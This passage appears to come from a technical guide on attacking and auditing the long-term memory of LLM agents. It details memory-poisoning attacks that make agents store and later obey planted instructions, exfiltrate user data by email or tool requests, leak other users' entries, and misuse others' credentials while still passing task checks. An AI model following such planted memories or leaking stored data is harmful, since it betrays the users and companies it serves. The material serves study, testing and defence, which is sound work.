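The warning label made almost no difference. Claude's 97.2% attack success rate across 36 tools means that the label coincided with at most one failed attack. However, the label was on the tool, while the memory entry looked like an ordinary user preference, which the agent is meant to act on. The test doesn't show whether a warning on the entry itself, such as "from an unverified email", would work better.

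Summarising before storage had the largest effect, but only on the write stage. The software stored the malicious policy in 61.1% to 63.9% of attempts, compared with 97.2% to 100% without summarising. Every stored policy then worked. Summarising therefore lowers $w$ in $w \cdot r \cdot a$ and leaves $a$ unchanged, so an auditor can't assume that a summarised entry is harmless.

The planted policies in this study were blunt, and the attacker spoke to the agent as a user. The high rates measure what happens after an instruction is stored, and an email from a stranger would first have to get the assistant to store its instruction as the clerk's preference.

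### When acting on a memory writes it again

The loop from reading back to writing can help a false entry persist. Suppose the assistant sends its question to the attacker's address, receives a polite reply and saves the note "Asked the packaging supplier's billing contact about the mismatch and received corrected details." The attacker only had to reply, and the store now contains a second entry that supports the first and records the assistant's own work. Retrieval has also reset the first entry's date. In the worked example, the false contact's score rises from 2.19 to 2.38, before counting the new note.

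Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberate version of this loop in *Zombie Agents*. An agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and stores part of them. In later sessions, the stored text makes the agent revisit the page. The page then enters the session as new content, and the normal memory update stores it again. The same instructions can also make the agent send out private data.

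The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory. The first was a sliding window, which always loads recent history and discards the oldest text when it runs out of space. Ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled. The self-renewing injection was still present in every round of a test that ran for more than 20 rounds, because deleting old text by age gives no protection if the agent keeps fetching a fresh copy.

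The second kind was a searched store of 3,000 entries. After 300 tasks that led the agent to the malicious page, the store held about 240 copies of the payload, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. The attackers had worded the copies to match many subjects. When the software selected 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious. But 300 visits is a lot of exposure, and these figures don't show the effect of a single visit.

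The agent carried out the malicious command in about 77% of later rounds when the store kept raw history, about 12% when an LLM first turned the history into reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it distilled refined lessons. Yang and colleagues think that these steps discard wordy injections as noise. The short tool policies of Xu and colleagues survived summarising much more often. The two experiments use different agents and measures, but their results are consistent with the view that rewriting removes long, conspicuous instructions more reliably than short statements that look useful.

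Prompt-based protections helped less. One repeated the user's task after the retrieved text, another warned the model about attempts to change its instructions, and a third put special marks around web content and told the model not to obey anything inside them. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each one. The third protection did not mark retrieved memory, so its instruction did not cover a payload retrieved from the store.

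### Signs in the agent's logs

To find planted memories in the read stage, an auditor first compares the assistant's plan with the clerk's request. That request mentions a supplier, an invoice and an order. If the plan refers to "the new billing contact", the word "new" came from somewhere other than the request. Such additions are often legitimate, since an assistant that remembers the clerk's preferences will mention things she didn't repeat. The auditor therefore traces each addition to a memory entry, and that entry to its source.

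Other signs include these:

- The agent skips a check because a note claims that someone has already done it, but the tool logs contain no such check.
- An entry cites more earlier cases than the store contains, or claims a perfect record over a large number of them.
- A note reads like the agent's internal record but came from an outside source, or many notes share the same opening and stock phrases.
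- The same few entries appear in searches on unrelated subjects, or make up a much larger share of the results than of the store.
- The agent visits a website or writes to an address that has no connection with the task.
- The agent returns to an old behaviour after a user has corrected it.

The signs of forged notes come largely from Karamchandani and colleagues, who found in a preliminary test that an attacker who knows the rules can evade them by paraphrasing. The signs are useful for finding careless forgeries. Comparing a claimed check with the tool logs is harder to evade, provided the attacker can't write to those logs.

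The auditor needs a record of each read that contains the query, the scores of the selected entries and of those just below the cutoff, the text as the model received it, its position in the input, and the tool calls that followed. In the invoice case, the entries just below the cutoff matter most if the software selects only one entry, because they show that the genuine contact was in the store and scored 0.22 lower than the selected entry.

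Xu and colleagues describe a test for whether memory caused a suspicious action. The auditor clears the session history, repeats the request in a test environment and records which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments. The auditor then repeats the request twice more, first with the suspect entry removed and then with the whole memory replaced by a copy known to be clean. If the assistant writes to the genuine address only when using the clean copy, another entry also contains the false contact, perhaps the note the assistant wrote after its first exchange with the attacker.

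## How private memories leak

An attacker may be just as interested in reading the assistant's memory as in corrupting it with the false billing contact. After a few months of invoices, the store holds the company's suppliers, the discounts they give, who approves payments and a good deal about the clerk herself. An attacker or a software fault can expose this information in four ways.

| Route | What it requires | What gets out |
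|---|---|---|
| Extraction by questions | A way to query an agent that searches other people's entries | Stored entries, a few at a time |
| Membership test | The same access, plus a statement to check | A yes or no about one entry |
| Retrieval across users | A missing ownership check, but no attacker | Another user's entry |
| Planted memory | One message that the agent reads and stores | What the user later says on a chosen subject |

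### Questions that draw out stored entries

Most extraction attacks exploit the memory search that an agent makes before it answers, as Gao, Chen and colleagues explain in *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). The attacker's question combines an anchor, which names a subject and so determines which entries the search returns, with a command to reproduce those entries. The attacker then changes the anchor and asks again. For example, a temporary worker with access to a shared invoice assistant might ask first about packaging, then about freight.

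MEXTRA, a 2025 attack, was an early demonstration that agents can leak private memories when they store past exchanges as worked examples. The attacker could only send queries and read the replies, yet recovered private exchanges between the agent and other users. A past question can be sensitive even without its answer. For example, a clerk's question about how to delay a payment could reveal that the company was short of cash.

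An attacker who uses a fixed list of questions soon gets back entries they already have. *ADAM*, an attack published in April 2026, therefore adapts its queries. It estimates how the stored entries are distributed and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose the next query. For example, if three questions about packaging return the same five entries, an adaptive attacker stops asking about packaging. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes *ADAM*'s approach as systematically mapping the store.

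*ADAM* reports attack success rates of up to 100%. Such a figure does not mean that the attacker obtained the whole store. Suppose an attempt counts as a success if it recovers at least one new record. An attacker asks $n = 30$ questions, each search returns $k = 5$ entries, and the store holds $N = 1{,}000$. All 30 attempts could succeed while recovering just 30 entries, or 3% of the store. Even if no entry ever came back twice, the share recovered could not exceed

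$$\frac{nk}{N} = \frac{30 \times 5}{1000} = 15\%.$$

A company worried about a single trade secret should look at the success rate, because one leaked entry may be enough to reveal it. To estimate how many people a breach affects, the company needs the share of entries recovered, the number of questions asked, and the size of the store.

*Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that summarising memory entries substantially reduced extraction with only a small loss of personalisation. However, a summary that still names a supplier and its discount would reveal what a competitor wants to know.

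### Testing whether the memory holds a known statement

Sometimes the attacker already has the information and wants to confirm it. A membership inference attack tests whether a given record is in a private collection. For example, a competitor may have heard that the packaging supplier gives the company a 12% discount. If the assistant's memory contains that statement, the rumour is probably true.

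Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, apply this to chat agents. A helper LLM turns the statement into several questions, each about one detail, such as the size of the discount or the date it began. The questions also ask how the agent knows. A second LLM then compares each answer with the original statement, and the attack averages the scores:

$$s = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_K}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of questions and $m_i$ is the second LLM's weighted score for the answer to question $i$. If $s$ reaches a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the statement is in memory. A single yes-or-no question would be less reliable, because the agent could guess the answer from related entries or general knowledge.

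The main experiments assume that the attacker has the exact wording of an entry that may be in the victim's memory and can question an agent that uses that memory. The attacker doesn't need to change the store or see the system prompt. In the black-box setting, which is the weakest, the attacker sees only the replies. The grey-box setting adds the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and the white-box setting adds the retrieved entries, which a developer might see in debugging logs.

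The table gives black-box results on Mem0 for three sets of conversations. AUC is the probability that a stored statement scores higher than an absent one. The other columns give the share of stored statements that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of absent ones. The older attack asks a series of direct questions about the statement.

| Conversations | MRMMIA, AUC | MRMMIA, identified | Older attack, AUC | Older attack, identified |
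|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerLTQA | 0.99 | 72.1% | 0.97 | 0.0% |
| LoCoMo | 0.97 | 45.2% | 0.88 | 0.0% |
| MSC | 0.99 | 83.8% | 0.98 | 42.7% |

The older attack has almost as high an AUC, but on two of the sets it identifies nothing at a low false-alarm rate. Even MRMMIA works better for checking a guess the attacker already has good reason to believe than for testing many speculative ones. If an attacker tests 1,000 guesses, of which ten are in memory, they would get about five correct identifications and ten false alarms at the LoCoMo rate. The tests used a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how a larger model would respond.

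If each user has a separate memory, an outsider would normally have to take over a user's account to ask these questions. An assistant that automatically answers suppliers' emails is an exception, because anyone who can email it can ask them.

### Retrieval that returns another user's entry

Similarity search has no notion of ownership. If a company keeps every branch's entries in one index, a clerk's question about packaging can match an entry from another branch. To prevent this, the software has to limit the search to

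$$M_u = \{m \in M : \text{user } u \text{ may read } m\}$$

before the model receives any results. Telling the model to ignore other people's entries is weaker, since it has already received them.

The case that Lin and colleagues call MemLeak involves retrieval across users. A separate benchmark, also named *MemLeak* (2026), tests whether an agent can recover a fact from a saved image after the user has retracted it, so its leakage rates don't measure retrieval across users.

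The software needs to check ownership at least when it searches, when it fetches an entry by its identifier, and when it changes an entry. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) tested a time-based search and a fetch by identifier in its own memory system. In 200 trials, neither returned one customer's personal entries to another. The test included a positive control, a case where retrieval should succeed, to rule out a broken search.

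Fetching an entry by its identifier is easy to overlook as a source of leaks because it involves no search. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a leak of this kind in a service shared by several groups of agents. The service had the requesting agent's identity, but its fetch function checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. An agent with a low trust level could therefore read another group's entry if it had the identifier. The developers fixed this on 31 May 2026, and none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.

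Requests to change an entry need the same check. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, considers an operator who guesses the identifier of another agent's entry and tries to approve, reject, merge or delete it. Its software looks up the entry by both identifier and owning agent. If they don't match, it returns the same error whatever the reason, so the operator can't tell why the request failed. However, everyone uses the same access token for the review interface, so it doesn't separate one human operator from another.

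A retrieved entry can also let an agent act on another user's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents that store several users' passwords and access tokens in shared memory. It separates exposure (the agent receives another user's credential), behaviour (the agent uses it) and state (the other user's account changes). Agents misused a credential mainly when the memory held none for the current user and returned a single one from someone else, worded as if it were the current user's. Misuse nearly disappeared when the user's own credential was also present.

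In 29 runs, the agent used another user's token and still passed the official task check, so the job would have looked complete to a clerk. Naming the owner in each memory entry makes this mistake less likely, but the other user's password still reaches the model, so the check at retrieval is still needed.

### A planted memory that sends data out later

Separate memories don't help if the user's own agent sends the information to an attacker. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, tested this on a simulated assistant that, like the invoice assistant, could read and send email. The attack proceeds as follows:

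1. The attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction. The user asks the assistant to read the mail, so the instruction arrives as the result of a tool call.
2. The assistant or its memory software stores the instruction. The user sees nothing unusual.
3. The entry has no visible effect while the user works on other subjects.
4. In a later session, the user discusses finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. The stored instruction makes the assistant email what the user said to the attacker.

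For the clerk, the critical moment might come when she asks about a supplier's bank details or her own tax return. The attacker doesn't have to know when she will ask.

Piet and colleagues used an automated search to improve the emails against a training version of the assistant, then tested the best ones on new cases. The table gives end-to-end success rates after 100 harmless sessions. For GPT-5, they reused the emails written for GPT-5-mini without adapting them.

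| Memory design | What reaches the model later | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, reused emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | Nothing from earlier sessions | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit list | The whole list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | The ten closest facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable chunks of past conversations | The eight closest chunks | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding window | The most recent history | 100% | 60% | 35% |

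The attack already worked when the user raised the sensitive subject in the next session, and its success rate did not decline systematically over the 100 sessions. But the success rate did depend on the order of the sessions. When the researchers shuffled them in 20 further trials, its standard deviation was 43 percentage points for searchable chunks and 33 for the sliding window, so small differences in the table, such as 80% versus 85%, mean little.

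The sliding-window result probably also depends on the size of the window. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled up, so a company can't be sure whether 100 sessions are enough to push out a planted instruction.

The attack rarely worked on GPT-5-mini with an explicit list but often did with Mem0. A likely reason is that the model has to call a tool to add to the list, whereas Mem0 extracts facts automatically. Gemini's 85% rate with the list shows that requiring a tool call doesn't protect every model. The trial used a version of Mem0 that reconciled new facts with old ones, so the Mem0 rates may not apply to the newer version, which only adds facts.

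The attacker in these tests knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and memory design, so the rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Someone attacking a public product could learn much of this by experimenting with their own account. Piet and colleagues note that security researchers have already demonstrated such leaks on ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper's four defences cut most of the rates to between 0% and 5%, but each made the assistant less useful.

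More recent models are also vulnerable. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tested planted memories with a memory system called Hindsight and reported privacy-leak success rates of 50.0% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 56.8% on GPT-5.6 Terra. Two other attacks in the same comparison scored 0% on both models.

Trojan Hippo steals what the user says after the attack, while SPORE, an attack by Gao and colleagues, targets entries already in the memory store. In SPORE, the attacker runs a tool that the victim's agent uses, such as a freight-tracking service. Agents often include retrieved information in their tool requests, so requests to this tool can carry that information to the attacker.

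SPORE gives the command once, and the agent keeps it in its session history. If every reply from the tool contained both an anchor and the command, the command would distort the search and keep bringing back the same entries. Later replies therefore contain only anchors, which steer the search towards parts of the store that the attacker hasn't seen. Agent frameworks typically allow only 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so the attack also leaves text in memory that makes the agent resume later.

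SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records from agents that used GPT-5-mini when the user could trigger the tool without limit, and 47.0% with 20 triggers. These figures are the share of the store that leaked, not a success rate per question. Each user's memory was separate throughout. The attack requires that the agent automatically search its memory whenever a tool replies, and that the user or company has already connected the malicious tool.

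### More disclosure without an attacker

Memory can also lead people to reveal more than they otherwise would. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users over 80 sessions each. They took 24 attributes for each user, such as age, income and health insurance, from a US Census Bureau survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and four other models took turns as the assistant.

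Only one of the two groups of assistants could consult summaries of earlier sessions, although the software kept summaries for both. After every fifth session, a model tried to infer the attributes from the full record. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how memory had changed the conversations.

An assistant's guesses about a user can feed back into its memory. Suppose a clerk mentions that she leaves early on Thursdays. In a later session, the assistant offers to finish an invoice "before you collect your daughter on Thursday", although she never mentioned a daughter. If she replies "yes, she has physiotherapy until June", the memory gains a fact about her family's health. If she ignores the remark, the summary may still record that she has a daughter.

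With memory, 38.1% of the assistant's replies carried forward a personal detail from an earlier session. Users' opening messages disclosed specific attributes at about the same rate with and without memory. After the assistant had replied, 18.5% of user messages disclosed them with memory and 12.1% without it. By the later sessions, a model could correctly infer more attributes from the memory group's records than from the other group's, whichever assistant the users had talked to. In earlier sessions, the memory group sometimes leaked less because its conversations were shorter, so a short trial could wrongly suggest that memory reduces leaks.

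To test whether the replies were the cause, the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of selected attributes. Removing them reduced the number of newly inferred values over ten sessions from 96 to 58 per 1,000 attributes. This drop was 2.3 times what the effect on single messages would predict, which suggests that each disclosure made later ones more likely.

Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and refusing to discuss the subject can be just as revealing. In runs where users were not allowed to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than those who had it. A refusal moved the model's next prediction 33 percentage points towards "not covered".

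Simulated users may be more forthcoming than real ones, but there is some evidence from people. In Kaneko and colleagues' pilot with eight participants, the model first inferred more attributes for every participant when memory was on. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longer-term study of personalised language models, found that memory led people to share more, particularly opinions and personal experiences. Both results mean that the record contains more for an attacker to take, though neither shows that anyone misused the information.

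Telling the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the gain in answer quality from memory. Filtering users' messages or stored memories lost much of that gain.

### A two-user test

An auditor can check for all four routes with two test accounts, A and B, set up as clerks at different branches. The test should run on a copy of the system with invented data and a mailbox that the auditor controls.

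1. **Plant and confirm.** Save 20 entries as A and 20 as B, each with a unique made-up code, so that a correct answer can't be a guess. Confirm that each user can retrieve their own entries.
2. **Ask across accounts.** As B, ask about A's subjects directly, in other words and while claiming to be A. The software must go by the login, not the claim. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, likewise pairs each question with an authenticated requester and expects a refusal or a redacted answer when that person lacks permission.
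3. **Use identifiers.** As B, try to read, edit, merge and delete A's entries through every interface that accepts an identifier. Then log in as A and check whether anything has changed.
4. **Test membership.** As B, ask about statements that A's store contains and similar ones that it doesn't. The answers, errors and refusals should not differ between the two groups.
5. **Plant a delayed leak.** Send A a test message that tries to have one of the codes forwarded to the auditor's mailbox when a certain subject comes up. Run some ordinary sessions, raise the subject, and inspect outgoing mail and every tool request.

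For each attempt, the auditor records whether the foreign entry reached the model, appeared in the reply, was sent out in a tool request or led to an account change. A refusal can hide a failure, because the model may have received the entry without repeating it. Another model or a better-worded question might then reveal the entry.

A test that finds no leaks should report how many attempts it made. If $n$ independent attempts produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is about 8% for 36 attempts and 1.5% for 200. Repeating one request 200 times doesn't count as 200 independent attempts, because it would never reveal a missing check on another interface. The auditor should spread the attempts over every way of reading or changing an entry, and repeat the test whenever someone adds a new one.

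## Testing a memory system stage by stage

The two-user test looks for entries that leave the store. A poisoning test has to follow a false item, such as the billing contact, from the message that carried it to a task weeks later. If the tester only checks whether the assistant wrote to the wrong address, a clean result can have several causes. The assistant may have ignored the notice, stored it but never retrieved it, or retrieved it but preferred the address on the invoice. These causes call for different fixes, so the tester has to measure storage, retrieval and behaviour separately.

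### A test procedure

The procedure below largely follows *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that traces one poisoned observation through several memory systems. The tester works on a copy of the invoice assistant, with invented suppliers and a mailbox the tester controls.

1. Choose a harmful action that the logs can confirm, such as sending a message to one particular test address.
2. Fill the memory with ordinary history by replaying past sessions through the normal write path. Include the genuine billing contact and a few old invoices from the same supplier, then save a copy of the store.
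3. Put one payload into content that the assistant will read during a task, in this case an email. Don't insert it into the database or send it as the clerk.
4. Let the session end, wait for any background consolidation, and compare the store with the saved copy.
5. Start fresh sessions with empty context windows and give the assistant ordinary tasks, some about the supplier and some about other things. Don't send anything further as the attacker.
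6. In each later session, record which entries the search returned, what the assistant did and what it wrote back to memory.
7. Restore the saved copy and run the same sessions without the payload.
8. Repeat the test with other wordings and with the payload arriving later in the sequence.

Testers need the run without the payload because memory can change an agent's behaviour with no attacker involved. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how harmless memory entries from earlier tasks affect safety in later, unrelated ones, which it calls temporal memory contamination. Without this control run, a tester could blame the payload for behaviour that the earlier entries would have caused anyway.

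The later sessions are still needed after inspecting the store in step 4. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a second paper named *MemPoison*, found that write-time checks let through records that look harmless. Some of these become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together, or when a later request contains a trigger.

### What each rate counts

Suppose a test has $J$ runs, each with one payload, and run $j$ has $L_j$ later sessions. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the payload or its meaning is in memory after the first session. For each later session $t$, let $u_{j,t}$ be 1 if the search returns a poisoned entry, and let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the harmful action. All three are 0 otherwise.

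The last column of the table uses invented results from 20 runs, each with ten later sessions. The assistant stored the payload in 12 runs and retrieved it in 60 later sessions. It acted on the payload in 15 of those 60 sessions, which came from five runs.

| Rate | Formula | Denominator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write success | $\frac{1}{J}\sum_j s_j$ | All runs | 12/20 = 60% |
| Retrieval success | $\frac{\sum_{j,t} u_{j,t}}{\sum_j L_j}$ | All later sessions | 60/200 = 30% |
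| Action given retrieval | $\frac{\sum_{j,t} u_{j,t}\,z_{j,t}}{\sum_{j,t} u_{j,t}}$ | Later sessions that retrieved the payload | 15/60 = 25% |
| Later tasks affected | $\frac{\sum_{j,t} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j L_j}$ | All later sessions | 15/200 = 7.5% |
| Runs affected | $\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\sum_t z_{j,t} \ge 1\big]$ | All runs | 5/20 = 25% |

The share of runs affected is the end-to-end success rate if the agent never takes the harmful action without the payload. It suits harms that are serious even if they happen only once, such as a fraudulent payment. It rises with the number of later sessions, so a figure from runs of 35 sessions isn't comparable with one from runs of three. The share of later tasks affected doesn't automatically rise with run length, and it measures how much of the agent's work goes wrong.

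*MemoryDojo* uses these five rates under other names. An LLM judge checks whether memory contains an exact copy of the payload, a reworded version, a fragment or none of it. Fragments count as successes for both storage and retrieval, so the benchmark's rates for these stages are somewhat higher than they would be if only entries that keep the whole meaning counted.

### One poisoned observation in five memory systems

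The benchmark contains 155 trajectories. Each is a series of sessions that share one memory, and each session has its own task. The tasks come from AgentDojo and cover four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In 93 trajectories all the tasks belong to one domain, and in 31 the domains alternate. The remaining 31 repeat the alternating sequences after a long history of harmless conversations.

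In each run, the researchers added one payload to one tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again. The payload was meant to give the agent a harmful habit, such as transferring $10 to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel.

The benchmark covers A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora, which links short facts to the original conversation passages. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, ran the agent, did the LLM work inside the memory systems and judged the results. The Mem0 set-up only added facts, as in Mem0's newer design. Each system kept its own search method and limits, which ranged from five notes in A-MEM to 20 results in Mem0, so the benchmark compares complete set-ups and can't isolate the effect of the storage format.

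The table gives the results for single-domain trajectories. "Plain" payloads are the researchers' unoptimised versions. "Optimised" payloads are versions that an LLM revised for each memory system, using trial runs in a separate simulated environment.

| System | Payload | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Plain | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
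| A-MEM | Optimised | 97.85% | 93.37% | 47.13% | 44.01% | 70.97% |
| Graphiti | Plain | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
| Graphiti | Optimised | 100.00% | 30.61% | 30.41% | 9.31% | 30.11% |
| Letta | Plain | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Letta | Optimised | 95.70% | 72.21% | 64.06% | 46.26% | 50.54% |
| Mem0 | Plain | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Mem0 | Optimised | 77.42% | 71.65% | 29.33% | 21.02% | 39.78% |
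| Memora | Plain | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Memora | Optimised | 98.92% | 92.81% | 32.07% | 29.76% | 66.67% |

Four of the five systems stored almost every plain payload, so the differences in their exposure appear at retrieval rather than in the write rate. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the payload word for word in a passage, but its search returned extracted relations that left the payload out. A tester who checked only the store would overestimate the immediate danger, but checking only the search results isn't enough either, because a different search setting might return the stored text.

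Letta and A-MEM also differ in how the harm is distributed across later tasks. With plain payloads, the attack affected 45.70% of A-MEM's runs but only 21.02% of its later tasks. For Letta, the figures were 16.67% and 15.30%, which suggests that the attack tended either to fail completely or to affect most later tasks. Letta's core memory loads in every session, which would explain this pattern.

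Optimising the payload moved Letta from the third-highest rate of harmful behaviour to the highest, from 15.30% to 46.26% of later tasks, while Graphiti's rate rose only from 7.76% to 9.31%. Letta already retrieved most plain payloads, and the main change was that the agent much more often acted on what it retrieved. Graphiti's search left the payload out about as often as before. A company that compared products using only plain payloads would therefore learn little about how well they withstand a determined attacker.

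Checking only the session in which the agent first reads a payload could mislead testers about which payload affects more later tasks. With Mem0, the agent carried out the plain payload in that first session in 20.97% of runs and the optimised payload in 9.68%. But the plain payload affected 7.90% of later tasks, while the optimised one affected 21.02%.

The same optimised payloads gave very different results with three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the payload in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.09% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent acted on the payload in 0.28% of later tasks on Graphiti and 48.66% on Memora. The researchers changed the agent's model and the memory's model together, so these figures don't show which change caused the differences.

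### When rates can be multiplied

For Mem0 with plain payloads, retrieval and action combine as follows:

$$0.5670 \times 0.1393 = 0.0790$$

The product matches the 7.90% of later tasks affected because the first figure is a share of all later sessions and the second is a share of the sessions counted in the first. Multiplying again by the write rate of 60.75% would give 4.8%, which is too low because sessions after a failed write already count as retrieval failures.

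In MPBench, the second rate is a share of successful writes, so the write rate does belong in the calculation. For the commands that take effect when the user says something like "yes", the end-to-end rates are

$$0.7600 \times 0.9276 \approx 0.705 \quad \text{on HERMES}$$

$$0.6789 \times 0.1379 \approx 0.094 \quad \text{on OpenClaw.}$$

The two agents' write rates are only eight percentage points apart, but the attack succeeds end to end more than seven times as often on HERMES.

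Multiplying stage rates that have been averaged across agents can give the wrong overall rate. Dash and colleagues report an average write rate of 50.46% and an average later rate of 41.05% for the two agents, which multiply to 20.7%. The earlier class-by-class calculation gave about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, which average 24%. The product of the averages is too low because the agent that stored more payloads also followed more of the ones it stored.

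### Persistence and propagation

A payload can reach a later session in two ways. In persistence, the search returns an entry that the poisoned session created or changed. In propagation, the search returns an entry written later that also carries the payload, perhaps because the agent acted on the original and saved a record of its work. *MemoryDojo* separates the two by comparing copies of the store made before and after the poisoned session.

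The benchmark leaves retrieved entries out of the record it saves after each session. Otherwise every retrieval would copy the old entry into a new one, creating false evidence of propagation. If a product does copy retrieved text back into memory, a test of that product should keep this behaviour, because it is part of the risk.

The table shows what the later sessions retrieved, as a share of all retrievals of the payload.

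| System | Included a later copy, plain | Included a later copy, optimised | Only later copies, plain | Only later copies, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 39.7% | 62.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| Graphiti | 18.2% | 37.3% | 5.5% | 17.5% |
| Letta | 22.7% | 53.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 21.9% | 46.1% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Memora | 37.7% | 52.3% | 6.6% | 12.5% |

Later copies rarely appeared without the original. The researchers suggest that seeing both makes the instruction look like an established requirement to agents, which could help explain why they acted on optimised payloads more often. This is unproven, because acting more often also produces more copies.

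These shares also indicate that a tester learns little by tracking a single entry identifier. In the optimised Letta runs, more than half of the retrievals included a copy whose identifier differed from the original's.

### Testing with a filled memory

Unlike a new assistant, which has an empty store, the clerk's assistant has two years of invoices in memory. To test the effect of earlier memories, the researchers replayed 31 conversation histories before starting the mixed-domain tasks. The histories averaged about 48 sessions and 500 messages each. The table compares the results with and without this history.

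| System | Retrieved, no history | Retrieved, with history | Later tasks affected, no history | Later tasks affected, with history | Runs affected, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% | 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% | 21.77% |
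| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% | 45.16% |

The systems stored the payload about as often as before, but retrieved it much less often because it now competed with other entries. The attack still reached at least one later task in 45.16% of Memora runs. So even when the rate per task is low, the chance that the attack eventually affects some task can be high.

Letta's zero looks like immunity, but it comes from a limited number of runs. The researchers tried four attack objectives on each of the 31 trajectories, which makes 124 runs. By the formula used earlier for leak tests, if the runs were independent, the true share of affected runs could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

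$$1 - 0.05^{1/124} \approx 2.4\%.$$

The runs are probably not independent, since each history and task sequence appears four times. In the extreme case, where all four runs of a trajectory always had the same outcome, there would be only 31 independent results and the limit would rise to about 9.2%.

The payload did not disappear completely either. The 31 sequences contain 680 tasks, 649 of them after the first session, which makes 2,596 later tasks across the four objectives. Letta returned some part of the payload in 7.94% of these, or about 206, but the agent never acted on it. The researchers think existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core and how it summarised new material. A different history might therefore produce a different result.

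Timing had a similar effect in the single-domain trajectories. When the optimised payload arrived halfway through, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.26% to 6.65% with Letta but rose slightly with Mem0, from 21.02% to 25.00%. Testers therefore can't assume that a payload in the first session is always the worst case.

The measured attack rate also depends on which later tasks are tested. In the mixed sequences without a history, Letta's agent carried out the attack in 38.06% of later tasks from the attacker's target domain and in 6.37% of other tasks. Graphiti's agent never carried it out outside the target domain. Testing the false billing contact mostly with calendar requests would lower the measured rate, so the tester should report results for related and unrelated tasks separately.

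### An attack optimised across all three stages

The attacker's wording has to work at the write stage, in the search and on the model, and wording that helps with one can hurt with another. Zang, Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), using four earlier attacks and four memory systems. Changes meant to improve retrieval lowered the average write success rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The retrieval rate was 93.1% when they placed the original text directly in the store, but 77.9% after the memory software rewrote it.

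The PipePoison attack adjusts its text based on which stage is failing in the attacker's own simulated agents. The attacker can't query the victim's agent or read its memory, and only publishes content the agent may come across.

The researchers tested the attack on 300 tasks with three agent frameworks and four memory systems, using GPT-5.4. Each victim's memory held 1,000 harmless entries, including the correct answers to the test questions. On average across the 12 combinations, agents stored the attacker's meaning in 76.1% of cases, retrieved an entry derived from the attack in 94.2% and did what the attacker wanted in 73.4%. Without the poisoned content, agents met the attacker's goal in 0.35% of cases, so the attack caused nearly all of the 73.4%.

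These three rates can't be multiplied because the retrieval rate includes entries that have lost the harmful meaning, which is also how it can exceed the write rate. Multiplying the write rate (76.1%) by the retrieval rate (94.2%) gives 71.7%, which is below the final rate of 73.4%. Dividing the final rate by the write rate is more useful. If every success required a successful write, about 96% of the payloads that kept their meaning in storage went on to influence the agent.

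The attack also worked on agents whose software, model or both differed from the attacker's simulations, succeeding in 58% to 74% of cases. Keeping the assistant's design secret is therefore a weaker defence, although these tests used only open-source frameworks and memory systems.

Several ordinary settings changed the result. The ranges below cover four combinations of simulated and real agents.

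| Setting | Less favourable to the attacker | More favourable to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Entries returned by the search | One: 34–39% | Five: 67–73% |
| Items in the tool result that carried the attack | Ten: 47–52% | One: 71–76% |

With 3,000 harmless entries in the store, the attack still succeeded in 59% to 69% of cases. The false notice may reach the invoice assistant alone or among thirty other messages, and a test should include both.

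### How realistic the published rates are

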